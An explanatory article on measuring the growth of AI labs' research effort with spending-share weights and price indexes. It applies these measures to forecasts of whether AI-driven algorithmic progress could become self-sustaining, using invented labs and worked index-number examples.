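# Measuring AI labs' research effort with price-adjusted input indexes

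## What research effort is and why forecasters want to measure it

Research effort is the combined quantity of inputs that an AI lab puts into improving its algorithms. The inputs are people, the computing power ("compute") they use to test ideas, and the compute they use to run AI models that help with the work. Effort differs from spending, because input prices change, and from discoveries, because research can go well or badly. To measure the growth of effort with a single number, economists propose weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending or, equivalently, dividing research spending by an index of input prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the method.

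### Value, price and quantity

If a lab's research budget triples in a year, whether it is doing three times as much research depends on what happened to prices. Here is an invented lab that buys only two things, researchers' time and chip-hours (one chip running for one hour).

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 50 at $1 million each | 100 at $1.5 million each | 2 times |
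| Compute | 12.5 million chip-hours at $4 | 75 million chip-hours at $2 | 6 times |
| Total budget | $100 million | $300 million | |

A lab's budget is the sum of price times quantity over everything the lab buys. Economists call this total nominal spending, meaning that it isn't adjusted for price changes. If a lab's wage bill triples while pay rises by half, the lab employs only twice as many people. If its compute bill triples while the price of compute halves, it gets six times as many chip-hours.

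The lab's effort has therefore grown by a factor of between two and six, depending on how much each input counts. Each input accounts for half of spending in both years, and weighting them by those shares gives a growth factor of 3.46. Dividing the growth in nominal spending by the lab's deflator, a price index, gives the same answer, since spending tripled, the deflator fell to 0.866 of its old level, and 3 divided by 0.866 is 3.46.

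The budget understates the growth of research in this example, but it can just as easily overstate it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate the returns to research, warns that spending is hard to convert into real inputs once a field absorbs a lot of resources, because extra money partly pushes up prices. Doubling the budget then buys less than double the research.

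### Three inputs, and what comes out

Cunningham and colleagues combine three inputs into research effort. Human researchers are the familiar one. The second is experimental compute, which a lab uses to test ideas, make synthetic data and train models that it never releases. The third, research inference, is compute for running AI models, such as coding agents, that do research work inside the lab. ("Inference" is the field's word for running a model after training.)

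The word "compute" has several meanings in this literature, so it helps to check which one an author means. The same chip can be used at different times for experiments, coding agents, or a final training run, which is the training that directly produces a released model. A final training run makes a better product, but it isn't an input to better algorithms, so it doesn't count as research effort.

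Research inference should be measured separately from experiments because it serves a different purpose. A model can use it to analyse finished experiments, predict the results of new ones, or come up with hypotheses. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, tested Claude Opus 5.0 at several levels of reasoning effort and found that its score rose as it used more inference for thinking. Researchers disagree about how far thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the premise that AI research needs both cognitive labour and research compute, so a shortage of compute could hold back research however much cognitive labour is available.

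Research can improve both algorithmic efficiency and capability, which need to be distinguished. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it triples when a new method reaches the same level with a third of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a reference point. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match its performance at predicting text by a factor of 700. Capability is what a model can do, and a lab can raise it without new ideas by training on more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could write working code and hold a conversation, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent.

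Research inputs can grow for decades without progress speeding up. The best-documented case is computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research effort as the industry's research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. From 1971 onward, this effort rose by a factor of 18, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Anyone who inferred effort from results would have missed the increase, because research productivity, the amount of progress per unit of effort, fell.

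### Log growth rates and elasticities

Growth factors multiply, which makes them awkward to average or compare, but their logarithms add. The log growth rate is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so it is ln 2, or about 0.69, for a doubling and ln 3, or about 1.10, for a tripling. A doubling followed by a tripling gives 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79, which is ln 6. A price that halves has a log growth rate of −0.69.

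The invented lab's spending on compute tripled (a log change of 1.10), while the price of compute halved (−0.69). Subtracting the price change from the spending change gives the change in quantity, 1.10 − (−0.69) = 1.79, which is a sixfold rise. Deflating a budget means doing this subtraction for all the inputs together.

For small changes, a log growth rate is nearly the ordinary percentage, so 5 percent growth is 0.049 in logs. For the changes common in AI, the two differ widely. A staff that grows 2.4-fold in a year has grown by 140 percent in ordinary terms and by 0.88 in logs. The GPT-2 figure is ln 700, or 6.55, over seven years, which is 0.94 a year, or an annual factor of about 2.5. Some published growth rates are log rates but aren't labeled that way. Bloom and colleagues describe the doubling of transistor counts every two years as growth of 35 percent a year, which is half of ln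 2. The ordinary annual increase is 41 percent.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with everything else held fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competition between AI developers, sets the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research compute at one half. Quadrupling research compute therefore only doubles the pace, because the log of the pace rises half as much as the log of compute, and half of ln 4 is ln 2.

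### The return to research

Forecasters want the growth of effort mainly because it is the bottom half of a fraction:

return to research = log growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ log growth of research effort

The return is the ratio of doublings in efficiency to doublings in effort. If both triple in a year, the return is 1. If efficiency triples while effort grows sixfold, the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 6 = 1.10 ÷ 1.79, or about 0.61.

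The size of this number starts to matter a great deal once AI systems do much of the research themselves. So far, labs have raised their effort mostly by hiring people and buying chips. But better algorithms also let the same chips do more research work, which produces still better algorithms. This loop could keep speeding up even if staff and hardware stopped growing, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, says this matters in practice because capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, and anyone judging the risks needs to know whether to expect that growth to speed up.

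Forethought illustrates the loop with a toy model in which AI systems do all the research and the hardware never changes. One AI system writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. Each later doubling takes more papers than the last, and whether progress speeds up depends on how many more. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, two systems need three months for the second, four systems need four and a half months for the third, and progress slows. If the second takes only three papers, two systems finish it in a month and a half, and if the difficulty keeps rising at that gentler rate, every doubling comes sooner than the one before. The pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice the work of the last, which is a return of 1.

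Real labs are not fully automated, so Cunningham and colleagues' general test multiplies the return to research by two further elasticities. The return still enters directly, so an error in the measured growth of effort directly affects the result.

Published estimates are close to the border. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects them and finds central values between 0.8 and 4. Tadepalli's own estimate of the return for efficiency is 1.07, which is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by research input growth of 0.86 a year. The 0.92 is based mainly on the compute needed to run models, while most earlier work looked at the compute needed to train them. The 0.86 is the growth of staff at AI labs. Forethought also relies on the number of human researchers as its proxy for effort.

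Headcount is easy to find, but it leaves out two of the three inputs. Erdil and colleagues list this omission among the ways to mismeasure inputs, because researchers may look like the whole input when growing compute for experiments also drives progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 in logs, which allows a rough correction. If a lab's research compute grew at that rate and its staff at 0.86, with half of spending on each, effort would grow at about 1.03, and Tadepalli's return would drop from 1.07 to 0.90. The even split is only illustrative, but it shows that ordinary assumptions can move the estimate below 1.

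Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of both efficiency and effort at ln 3 a year, which gives a return of 1. The effort figure is partly an assumption, because they do not know how labs divide their spending among the inputs.

Forecasters face larger unknowns than research effort. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true growth of research inputs would remove 11 percent of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, while learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent. METR considers the most uncertain link to be how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. The 11 percent may be too low, though, because Tadepalli's range for input growth comes from headcount figures alone. Effort is also practical to measure, since a lab could compute it from its own accounts of what it spends and the prices it pays.

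Even a perfect measure of effort would leave the fraction with two weaknesses. First, dividing one growth rate by the other gives the exact return only when both rates have been steady, and Erdil and colleagues recommend the method for back-of-the-envelope work. Second, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates come from years when compute was also growing rapidly. Some of the progress they attribute to better software may have depended on the extra compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute.

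### What would make the measure stable

A measure of effort is stable if its growth rate changes little under reasonable changes in how analysts construct it. A stable measure can still be inaccurate, as headcount would be if it missed most of what a lab does. But if two careful analysts can measure the same lab's effort and get very different growth rates, neither rate is much use in the fraction above.

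The choice of formula is one reason they can differ. At the first year's prices, the invented lab's researchers and chip-hours would have cost $100 million in the first year and $400 million in the second, so effort quadrupled. At the second year's prices, the first year's purchases would still have cost $100 million, because more expensive researchers and cheaper chips happen to cancel out, while the second year's cost $300 million, so effort only tripled. Both calculations are defensible, and the figure of 3.46 lies between them.

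The linking period also affects the index. An analyst can compare January with December directly, or compare each month with the next, updating the weights each time, and multiply the results. If the lab shifted money from people to chips and partly back during the year, only the monthly chain reflects both shifts.

The measured change in an input's price also depends on the unit. Suppose a new chip does twice as many calculations per hour as the old one and rents for $6 an hour instead of $4. The price of a chip-hour has risen by half, but the price of a calculation has fallen by a quarter. The same problem arises with researchers, since a lab can count people or hours, or give senior people more weight than new graduates.

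Even analysts who agree on all of this must choose a source for their prices. For compute, they might use a cloud company's posted rate, the rate in a long-term contract, or the lab's own cost of owning and powering its chips, and these can change at different rates.

Measures of research effort can disagree more on some questions than on others and still be useful. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of deciding which firms' research counted toward better chips. Across the industry-wide versions, the growth in effort since 1971 ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold, but their conclusion held because research productivity fell steeply in every version. For the AI question, much smaller disagreements matter. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year when the invented lab's effort grows either threefold or fourfold, the return to research is either 1.00 or 0.79.

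## Why spending shares can serve as weights

An input's share of spending can serve as its weight because, under certain conditions, it equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input, which is what an index of growth needs. Cunningham and colleagues derive this mainly from the assumption that a lab buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the amount of research it wants to do. The result doesn't imply that a lab spending half its research budget on compute gets half its research from compute.

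### From the budget to the weights

Suppose a lab spends $50 million on researchers and $50 million on compute. If this is the cheapest mix for the research effort it produces, the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise, the lab could get more effort for the same money by moving a dollar from the input that adds less to the one that adds more.

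Suppose the lab buys one percent more compute, for $0.5 million. If effort grows in proportion to the inputs, one percent more of every input would cost $1 million and raise effort by one percent. Since a dollar adds the same effort wherever the lab spends it, the $0.5 million raises effort by half a percent. The elasticity of effort with respect to compute is therefore 0.5, the same as compute's share of the budget.

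For the general case, let R be effort, Xᵢ the quantity of input i and pᵢ its price. The marginal product of an input, ∂R/∂Xᵢ, is the extra effort from one more unit of it. At the lowest cost, every input satisfies

pᵢ = μ × ∂R/∂Xᵢ

where μ is the cost of one more unit of effort, whichever input supplies it. Putting this into the formula for the spending share Sᵢ makes μ cancel:

Sᵢ = pᵢXᵢ ÷ Σⱼ pⱼXⱼ = (∂R/∂Xᵢ)Xᵢ ÷ Σⱼ (∂R/∂Xⱼ)Xⱼ

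If doubling every input doubles effort, which economists call constant returns to scale, a theorem of Euler's makes the last sum equal R. What remains is (∂R/∂Xᵢ) × (Xᵢ/R), the definition of an elasticity. The growth of effort is then each input's growth times its elasticity, added up:

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Here L is human researchers, E is experimental compute, K is research inference, and each g is a log growth rate.

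Suppose after a year the lab has twice as many researchers at the same pay, and four times as many chip-hours at half the price. Spending on each has doubled, so the shares are still 50/50. The log of effort has grown by 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 1.04, which means effort has grown by a factor of 2.83.

Deflating the budget gives the same answer. Spending doubled, which is a rise of 0.69 in logs. Pay didn't change and the price of compute fell by 0.69, so the share-weighted price index fell by 0.35. Subtracting price growth from spending growth gives 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04. The two methods must agree because growth in spending on any input equals growth in its price plus growth in its quantity. This is true even if the lab is badly run, but whether the weighted quantity measures research effort depends on how the lab behaves.

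Even with the wrong weights, the answer must lie between two and four, and if researchers and compute had both tripled, the weights would make no difference. The formula is exact only over short periods. Over longer ones, the shares change and the choice of index formula starts to matter.

### Whether labs buy the cheapest mix

Spending shares give the right weights if a lab buys its research inputs sensibly, even if it gets the size of its research programme badly wrong. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* separates two decisions. The lab decides how much research to do, along with how much compute to put into training and serving its models, and it decides how to do that research at the lowest cost. The weights require economising only in the second decision, so the assumption is weaker than it sounds. It may still look strange, because labs race each other and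 pay for much of their spending with investors' money.

Cost shares reveal elasticities even when a firm has market power over its customers, as long as it buys its inputs in competitive markets. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026), a study of the privatisation of state firms in China, points out that even a monopolist wants to minimise the cost of whatever it produces.

Labs can misjudge how much an extra chip-hour or researcher would add. Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending shares are still informative in that case, because they reflect the lab's own beliefs about marginal products. They call this a bound, which seems too strong, since a belief can be wrong by any amount. A better defence is that a lab's managers know which teams are waiting for chips and which are short of people, information that an outsider choosing different weights would lack.

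The paper's lead author had raised a sharper objection a few months earlier in *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), which argues that spending shares will poorly predict the value of AI agents' work. Broadly, an agent can either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all. A little spending on agents therefore solves many problems, but further spending soon solves very few more.

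Suppose a lab spends $10 million on agents whose work is worth $50 million. If $10 million is the best amount to spend, another $100,000 adds $100,000 of value. Spending 1 percent more therefore adds 0.2 percent more value, so the elasticity is 0.2, which equals spending divided by value. Spending understates the agents' total contribution by a factor of five, but it correctly measures the value of slightly more agent time.

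An index of growth needs the second of these numbers, so the objection doesn't invalidate it. But the share can't be read as the loss the lab would suffer if its agents disappeared. For the same reason, the index can miss a large gain when a lab goes from no agents to many between two measurements.

### Constant returns as a convention

Doubling all of a lab's inputs may not double its discoveries, because teams duplicate each other's work and spend more time coordinating. Cunningham and colleagues say that assuming constant returns is still harmless, because effort has no natural unit.

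Suppose doubling all the inputs produces 1.41 times as many discoveries. One analyst could say that effort rose 1.41-fold and discoveries rose in proportion. Another could say that effort doubled and discoveries respond to it with an elasticity of one half. The second description defines effort to have constant returns to scale, so doubling all the inputs doubles effort. Switching to the first description halves the measured growth rate of effort and doubles the return to research. It also halves the measured response of effort to better AI, so the product of that response and the return to research, which helps determine whether an acceleration sustains itself, stays the same.

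This works as long as crowding is equally severe at every size and for every mix of inputs. If returns on agents diminish faster than returns on people, as Cunningham argues, a lab's overall returns to scale change as it shifts spending towards agents. The spending shares still give the right relative weights at each moment, but the return to research changes over time. An analyst could therefore measure last year's effort correctly and still go wrong by applying a return from the years when people did nearly all the work.

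### When compute is worth more than it costs

The derivation also assumes that a lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at the price it pays. This often looks doubtful for compute. A lab may have a contract for a fixed number of chips and want many more than its supplier can deliver. One more chip-hour would then be worth more to the lab than the price it pays. Economists call this value the shadow price, and it can be well above the invoice price.

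Suppose compute in the example is worth twice its price. At shadow prices, the first year's compute is worth $100 million and the researchers $50 million, so compute's weight is two thirds instead of one half. The log of effort then grows by 0.33 × 0.69 + 0.67 × 1.39 = 1.16, so effort grows by a factor of 3.17 instead of 2.83. In general, if compute has a spending share S and is worth m times its price, its weight is mS ÷ (mS + 1 − S). Even if compute were worth five times its price, its weight would be five sixths and effort would grow by a factor of 3.56.

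That error isn't large for this subject, but it can matter. If algorithmic efficiency tripled in the same year, the return to research would be 1.06 with the invoice weights and 0.95 with the shadow weights. Deflating the budget doesn't avoid the problem, because the price index uses the same shares.

Rationing is at least plausible. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year at OpenAI and 10-fold a year at Anthropic. A lab whose sales grow tenfold while the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold has to earn far more per chip, get chips much faster than the industry adds them, or run short of chips for some uses. Research competes with customers for the same chips. These growth rates don't measure how far the shadow price is above the market price.

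*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses rental rates as the price of compute and concedes that the chip market isn't competitive, because Nvidia has a huge share of it. But a high markup doesn't distort the weights if the lab can buy all it wants at the marked-up price, which it can't do in a shortage.

Hiring one more researcher can also cost a lab more than one salary, if it forces the lab to raise the pay of its existing researchers. The lab then stops hiring earlier than the salary alone would suggest, and the wage bill understates the weight of researchers. This error runs in the opposite direction from the one caused by compute rationing, so the two could partly cancel.

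For ordinary firms, economists can model such gaps directly. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change*, for example, lets what capital costs its user differ from its shadow price. For labs, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They propose it for studying how well the inputs replace each other, but the answers would also give rough weights without using prices. If doubling both would double progress, an answer of 41 percent more from compute alone implies a compute weight of one half, and 59 percent implies two thirds. It is unclear whether managers could tell those two cases apart.

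### One number for people and machines

Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experiments and AI agents into one number by assuming that all three interact with the existing stock of algorithmic progress in the same way. This assumption is convenient because it lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI research will do.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a single number for past progress can capture a lab's prospects. The model replaces the single stock of ideas with a combination of easy and hard ones. Agents quickly use up the easy ideas and then struggle. Two labs with equally efficient algorithms could therefore have different prospects if one has used up its easy ideas and the other, whose people worked on hard and easy ideas together, still has some left.

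Some experimental evidence supports this. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. From interviews with human contributors, the researchers estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each one percent of speedup. The agents found gains cheaply at first, but their performance roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, so it shows that the pattern can occur but is only weak evidence of how common it is.

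The plateau in returns to agent time is less of a problem for measuring past effort than for forecasting. A lab that reaches the plateau has little reason to spend more on agents, so their share of spending stays small and the index gives little weight to additional agent time. Forecasting, however, requires assuming that the return to research estimated from years when humans did the research will still hold when agents do much of the searching.

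### When growth is not steady

Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives the exact return only when growth is steady. A more general equation from Cunningham and colleagues shows why:

yearly change in ln g_A = ε_R g_R − (1 − ε_A) g_A

Here g_A is the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The elasticity ε_R measures how new improvements respond to effort, and ε_A measures how they respond to the efficiency already reached. When g_A is constant, the left side is zero, so the return, g_A ÷ g_R, equals ε_R ÷ (1 − ε_A).

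When progress is speeding up, the ratio understates the return because efficiency growth hasn't caught up with effort growth. Suppose both elasticities are one half, so the true return is 1. If effort goes from tripling each year to growing ninefold each year, efficiency at first still triples. Dividing the log growth rate of efficiency by that of effort at that moment would give 0.5.

Progress has probably sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous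 pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. The steady-growth assumption would hold at 1.1 but clearly not at 2.9. Outsiders can't easily narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the steady-growth formula to hold if AI starts to speed up research strongly. Their estimate for the past avoids this problem because its figure for efficiency growth dates from 2024, before coding agents spread. An estimate for 2026 would need the full equation, including separate values for the two elasticities.

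The weights also affect estimates of how much AI has already helped researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of capabilities progress, algorithmic discoveries must be coming about two to three times as fast. Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weights. With compute unchanged, labour must then become four to nine times as effective, because a weight of one half turns a fourfold gain in labour into a twofold gain in effort. If compute's true weight were two thirds, as in the rationed lab, the same acceleration would require labour to become 8 to 27 times as effective. The same change in weight moved effort growth only from 2.83 to 3.17, so the weights matter much more when inferring labour's gain from the pace of discovery than when calculating effort growth from its inputs.

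### The calibration and its threshold

Written out, the test that Cunningham and colleagues use for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

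Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1 depends on research effort tripling each year. Estimates of staff growth at leading labs range from twofold to threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold for both staff and experimental compute, so the split of spending between those two makes no difference. Research inference could change the estimate of effort growth, since OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inference is still a small share of spending.

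The response of capability to efficiency is set at 6.5, because a 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one unit in logs) goes with 6.5 more points on the capability index. This assumes that better algorithms help as much as extra compute. The response of research effort to capability is unknown. The product of the two responses exceeds one only if this second response is greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

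This threshold moves with the measured growth of effort. If efficiency still triples every year, the results are:

| Yearly growth of effort | Return to research | Effort gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.58 | about 10% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | about 15% |
| 5-fold | 0.68 | about 23% |

Slower effort growth means each unit of effort has achieved more, so the loop requires a smaller contribution from better AI. The rationing example has a smaller effect, raising the threshold from 14.6 to 16.2 percent. Efficiency growth matters at least as much as effort. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With effort still tripling, that rate would cut the threshold to about 7 percent.

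The paper compares the 15 percent with a rough observed figure of 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, though the paper describes that figure as very likely too high. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives 0.087 per point, or about 9 percent.

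The 9 percent estimate is fragile because the reported fourfold productivity gain comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and so shouldn't be combined with the 16-point gap. Uncertainty in the index matters less. At the extremes of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals, the gap ranges from 12.5 to 20 points and the result from 7 to 11 percent.

A gain in people's productivity isn't an equal gain in effort, since experiments still need compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this but don't correct for it. If labour has half the weight, a fourfold gain in labour productivity only doubles effort, and 9 percent a point becomes about 4. The reported fourfold gain may also be too high. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code is as good line for line, Kwa infers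 that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. A twofold gain would give about 4 percent a point even before allowing for compute.

More recent reports suggest the opposite. Cotra says that Anthropic staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, roughly half a year after the fourfold figure. If capability rose at Epoch AI's frontier trend of 14 points a year, the gain tripled over 7 points, or 16 percent a point, which is just above the threshold. Giving labour half the weight lowers this to 8 percent a point. These numbers are rough and come from different kinds of surveys, but they suggest that the current rate could be much higher than the average since early 2025. METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the whole calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

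Spending shares offer a separate check. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a better model works like a larger number of AI researchers, the response of effort to capability equals inference's share of research spending times γ, the amount of extra inference one index point is worth. Estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on inference if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. Even the 9 percent would require a share of at least 29 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the share is still low. Staff may be overstating their gains, or γ may be too small because a stronger model can do tasks that no number of weaker ones could.

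## Index formulas when one price moves fast

A lab's spending shares change as it buys more of whatever has become cheaper, so anyone measuring growth over a whole year has to choose which shares, or which prices, to use. The choice hardly matters when prices move slowly, but the price of compute can move fast enough that reasonable choices give very different answers.

Another invented lab starts with 100 researchers and 100 units of compute. One unit is the compute that costs as much as one researcher in the first year.

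| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Pay | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Units of compute | 100 | 600 | 6 |
| Price of compute | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total spending | 200 | 540 | 2.70 |

Compute's share of spending rises only from 50 to 56 percent, because most of the extra quantity is offset by the lower price.

### The formulas

As before, p is an input's price, X its quantity and S its spending share, but the subscripts now stand for years. Σ means the sum over all inputs.

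The Laspeyres index values both years' purchases at the first year's prices:

Laspeyres = Σ p₁X₂ ÷ Σ p₁X₁ = 800 ÷ 200 = 4.00

The Paasche index values both at the last year's prices:

Paasche = Σ p₂X₂ ÷ Σ p₂X₁ = 540 ÷ 170 = 3.18

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of these two:

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = √(4.00 × 3.18) = 3.56

The Törnqvist index weights each input's log growth by the average of its shares in the two years:

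ln Törnqvist = Σ ½(S₁ + S₂) × ln(X₂ ÷ X₁) = 0.472 × 0.693 + 0.528 × 1.792 = 1.273

This is a growth factor of 3.57.

The Divisia index updates the shares continuously. At each moment t, it multiplies each input's log growth rate g by its current share, and it adds up the results over the year:

ln Divisia = ∫ Σ S(t) g(t) dt

The share-weighted formula that Cunningham and colleagues use for research effort is a Divisia index. It requires continuous data, but real labs' accounts are monthly, quarterly or yearly, so anyone applying it to a lab has to approximate it with one of the other formulas. If all the lab's prices and quantities change at constant log rates through the year, the Divisia index is also 3.57.

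Each formula has a counterpart for prices, which swaps the roles of p and X. Dividing spending growth by a Laspeyres price index gives a Paasche quantity index. The lab's Laspeyres price index, which prices the first year's purchases in both years, falls to 0.85, and dividing the spending growth of 2.70 by 0.85 gives 3.18. An analyst who deflates a budget with a fixed basket of last year's inputs is therefore choosing the lowest of the four quantity indexes, perhaps unknowingly.

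Dividing the growth factor of spending, 2.70, by the Fisher price index, 0.757, gives the Fisher quantity index exactly. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, prefer Fisher to Törnqvist because Törnqvist price and quantity indexes don't multiply exactly to the growth of spending. For this lab the discrepancy is trivial, since the two Törnqvist indexes multiply to 2.69997.

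A simpler method is to deflate the whole budget by one input's price. Using pay alone gives 2.70 ÷ 1.2 = 2.25, the growth in the number of researchers the budget could hire if spent entirely on pay. Using the price of compute alone gives 2.70 ÷ 0.5 = 5.40, the growth in the amount of compute the budget could buy if spent entirely on compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that no ready-made deflator suits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages don't.

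### Why the answers differ

A researcher counts as much as one unit of compute at the first year's prices and 2.4 units at the second year's. Since compute grew the most, the first year's prices give the higher growth factor.

Steindel's 1995 New York Fed article, *Chain-weighting*, illustrates the problem using the example of a factory that switches from making widgets to making computers when the two cost the same to make and sell for the same price. The factory is no more productive than before. But if computers used to be more expensive than widgets, valuing its output at the old prices makes the switch look like growth. Similarly, if the lab swaps one researcher for 2.4 units of compute in year 2, its spending doesn't change, and its effort barely changes if it was already buying the cheapest mix. The Laspeyres index still rises by 1.4 units.

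The two indexes would agree if either relative prices or relative quantities had stayed the same. They differ here because the input that became cheaper also grew faster. Measuring growth at old prices therefore overstates it, which economists call substitution bias.

The true change in effort lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes if the lab buys the cheapest mix of inputs, effort has constant returns to scale, and the way inputs combine into effort hasn't changed.

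- At year 1 prices, the lab could have produced its year 2 effort for at most 800, by buying the inputs it actually used in year 2. A mix better suited to those prices might have cost less. Year 1's effort cost 200, and cost is proportional to effort, so effort grew at most 4.00-fold.
- At year 2 prices, the lab could have produced its year 1 effort for at most 170. Year 2's effort cost 540, so effort grew at least 3.18-fold.

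Unadjusted spending growth, 2.70, lies outside these limits, as do the figures of 2.25 and 5.40 from the single-price deflators. Under the three assumptions, all three are wrong, regardless of the details of how the lab does research.

The limits also provide a check on the assumptions, at least one of which must be wrong if the lower limit exceeds the upper one. If the price of compute had doubled instead of halving, with the same growth in quantities, the Laspeyres index, which is the upper limit, would still be 4.00, but the Paasche index, which is the lower limit, would be 4.50. A lab that shifts toward an input whose relative price has risen has either changed how it does research or wasn't buying the cheapest mix in one of the years.

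Averaging the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes works well because their errors are nearly equal and in opposite directions. In logs, the Laspeyres index is 0.113 above the Törnqvist index and the Paasche index is 0.117 below it. Their geometric mean, the Fisher index, therefore differs from the Törnqvist index by only 0.2 percent.

### Diewert's case for superlative indexes

Until the 1970s, economists had no strong theoretical reason to prefer one way of averaging to another. Diewert (1976), in *Exact and superlative index numbers*, provided one by showing which index exactly measures growth in output or effort for a given relationship between inputs and results.

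For the Törnqvist index, the relationship is the translog function, in which the log of effort is a quadratic function of the logs of the inputs. With constant returns and two inputs, it can be written as

ln(R ÷ L) = a₀ + a × ln(E ÷ L) + ½b × [ln(E ÷ L)]²

where R is effort, L researchers and E compute. The elasticity of effort with respect to compute is then a + b × ln(E ÷ L), a straight line in the log of the ratio of compute to researchers. The average of a straight line between two points is just the average of its values at the ends. That is why averaging the first and last spending shares gives the exact answer, without any need to estimate a or b.

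This holds for the invented lab. Its ratio of compute to researchers rises from 1 to 3, and compute's share rises from 0.500 to 0.556, so a is 0.5 and b is 0.0556 ÷ ln 3, or 0.051. The formula then gives growth in effort per researcher of 0.580 in logs. Adding 0.693 for the doubling of researchers gives 1.273, the same as the Törnqvist index.

No one knows whether a lab's research follows a translog function, but the translog can match the level, slopes and curvature of any smooth function at a chosen point, so it approximates that function well nearby. Diewert called an index "superlative" if it is exact for a function this flexible. The Fisher index also qualifies, because it is exact when the square of effort is a quadratic function of the inputs.

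Trying a different function, one with a constant elasticity of substitution, gives some idea of how much the assumption matters. This elasticity measures how strongly the ratio of two inputs responds to their relative price. With this function, the invented figures imply that the lab's elasticity is about 1.25 and that its effort grew 3.572-fold. The Törnqvist index is 3.571 and the Fisher index is 3.565, so either would be accurate enough for any practical purpose.

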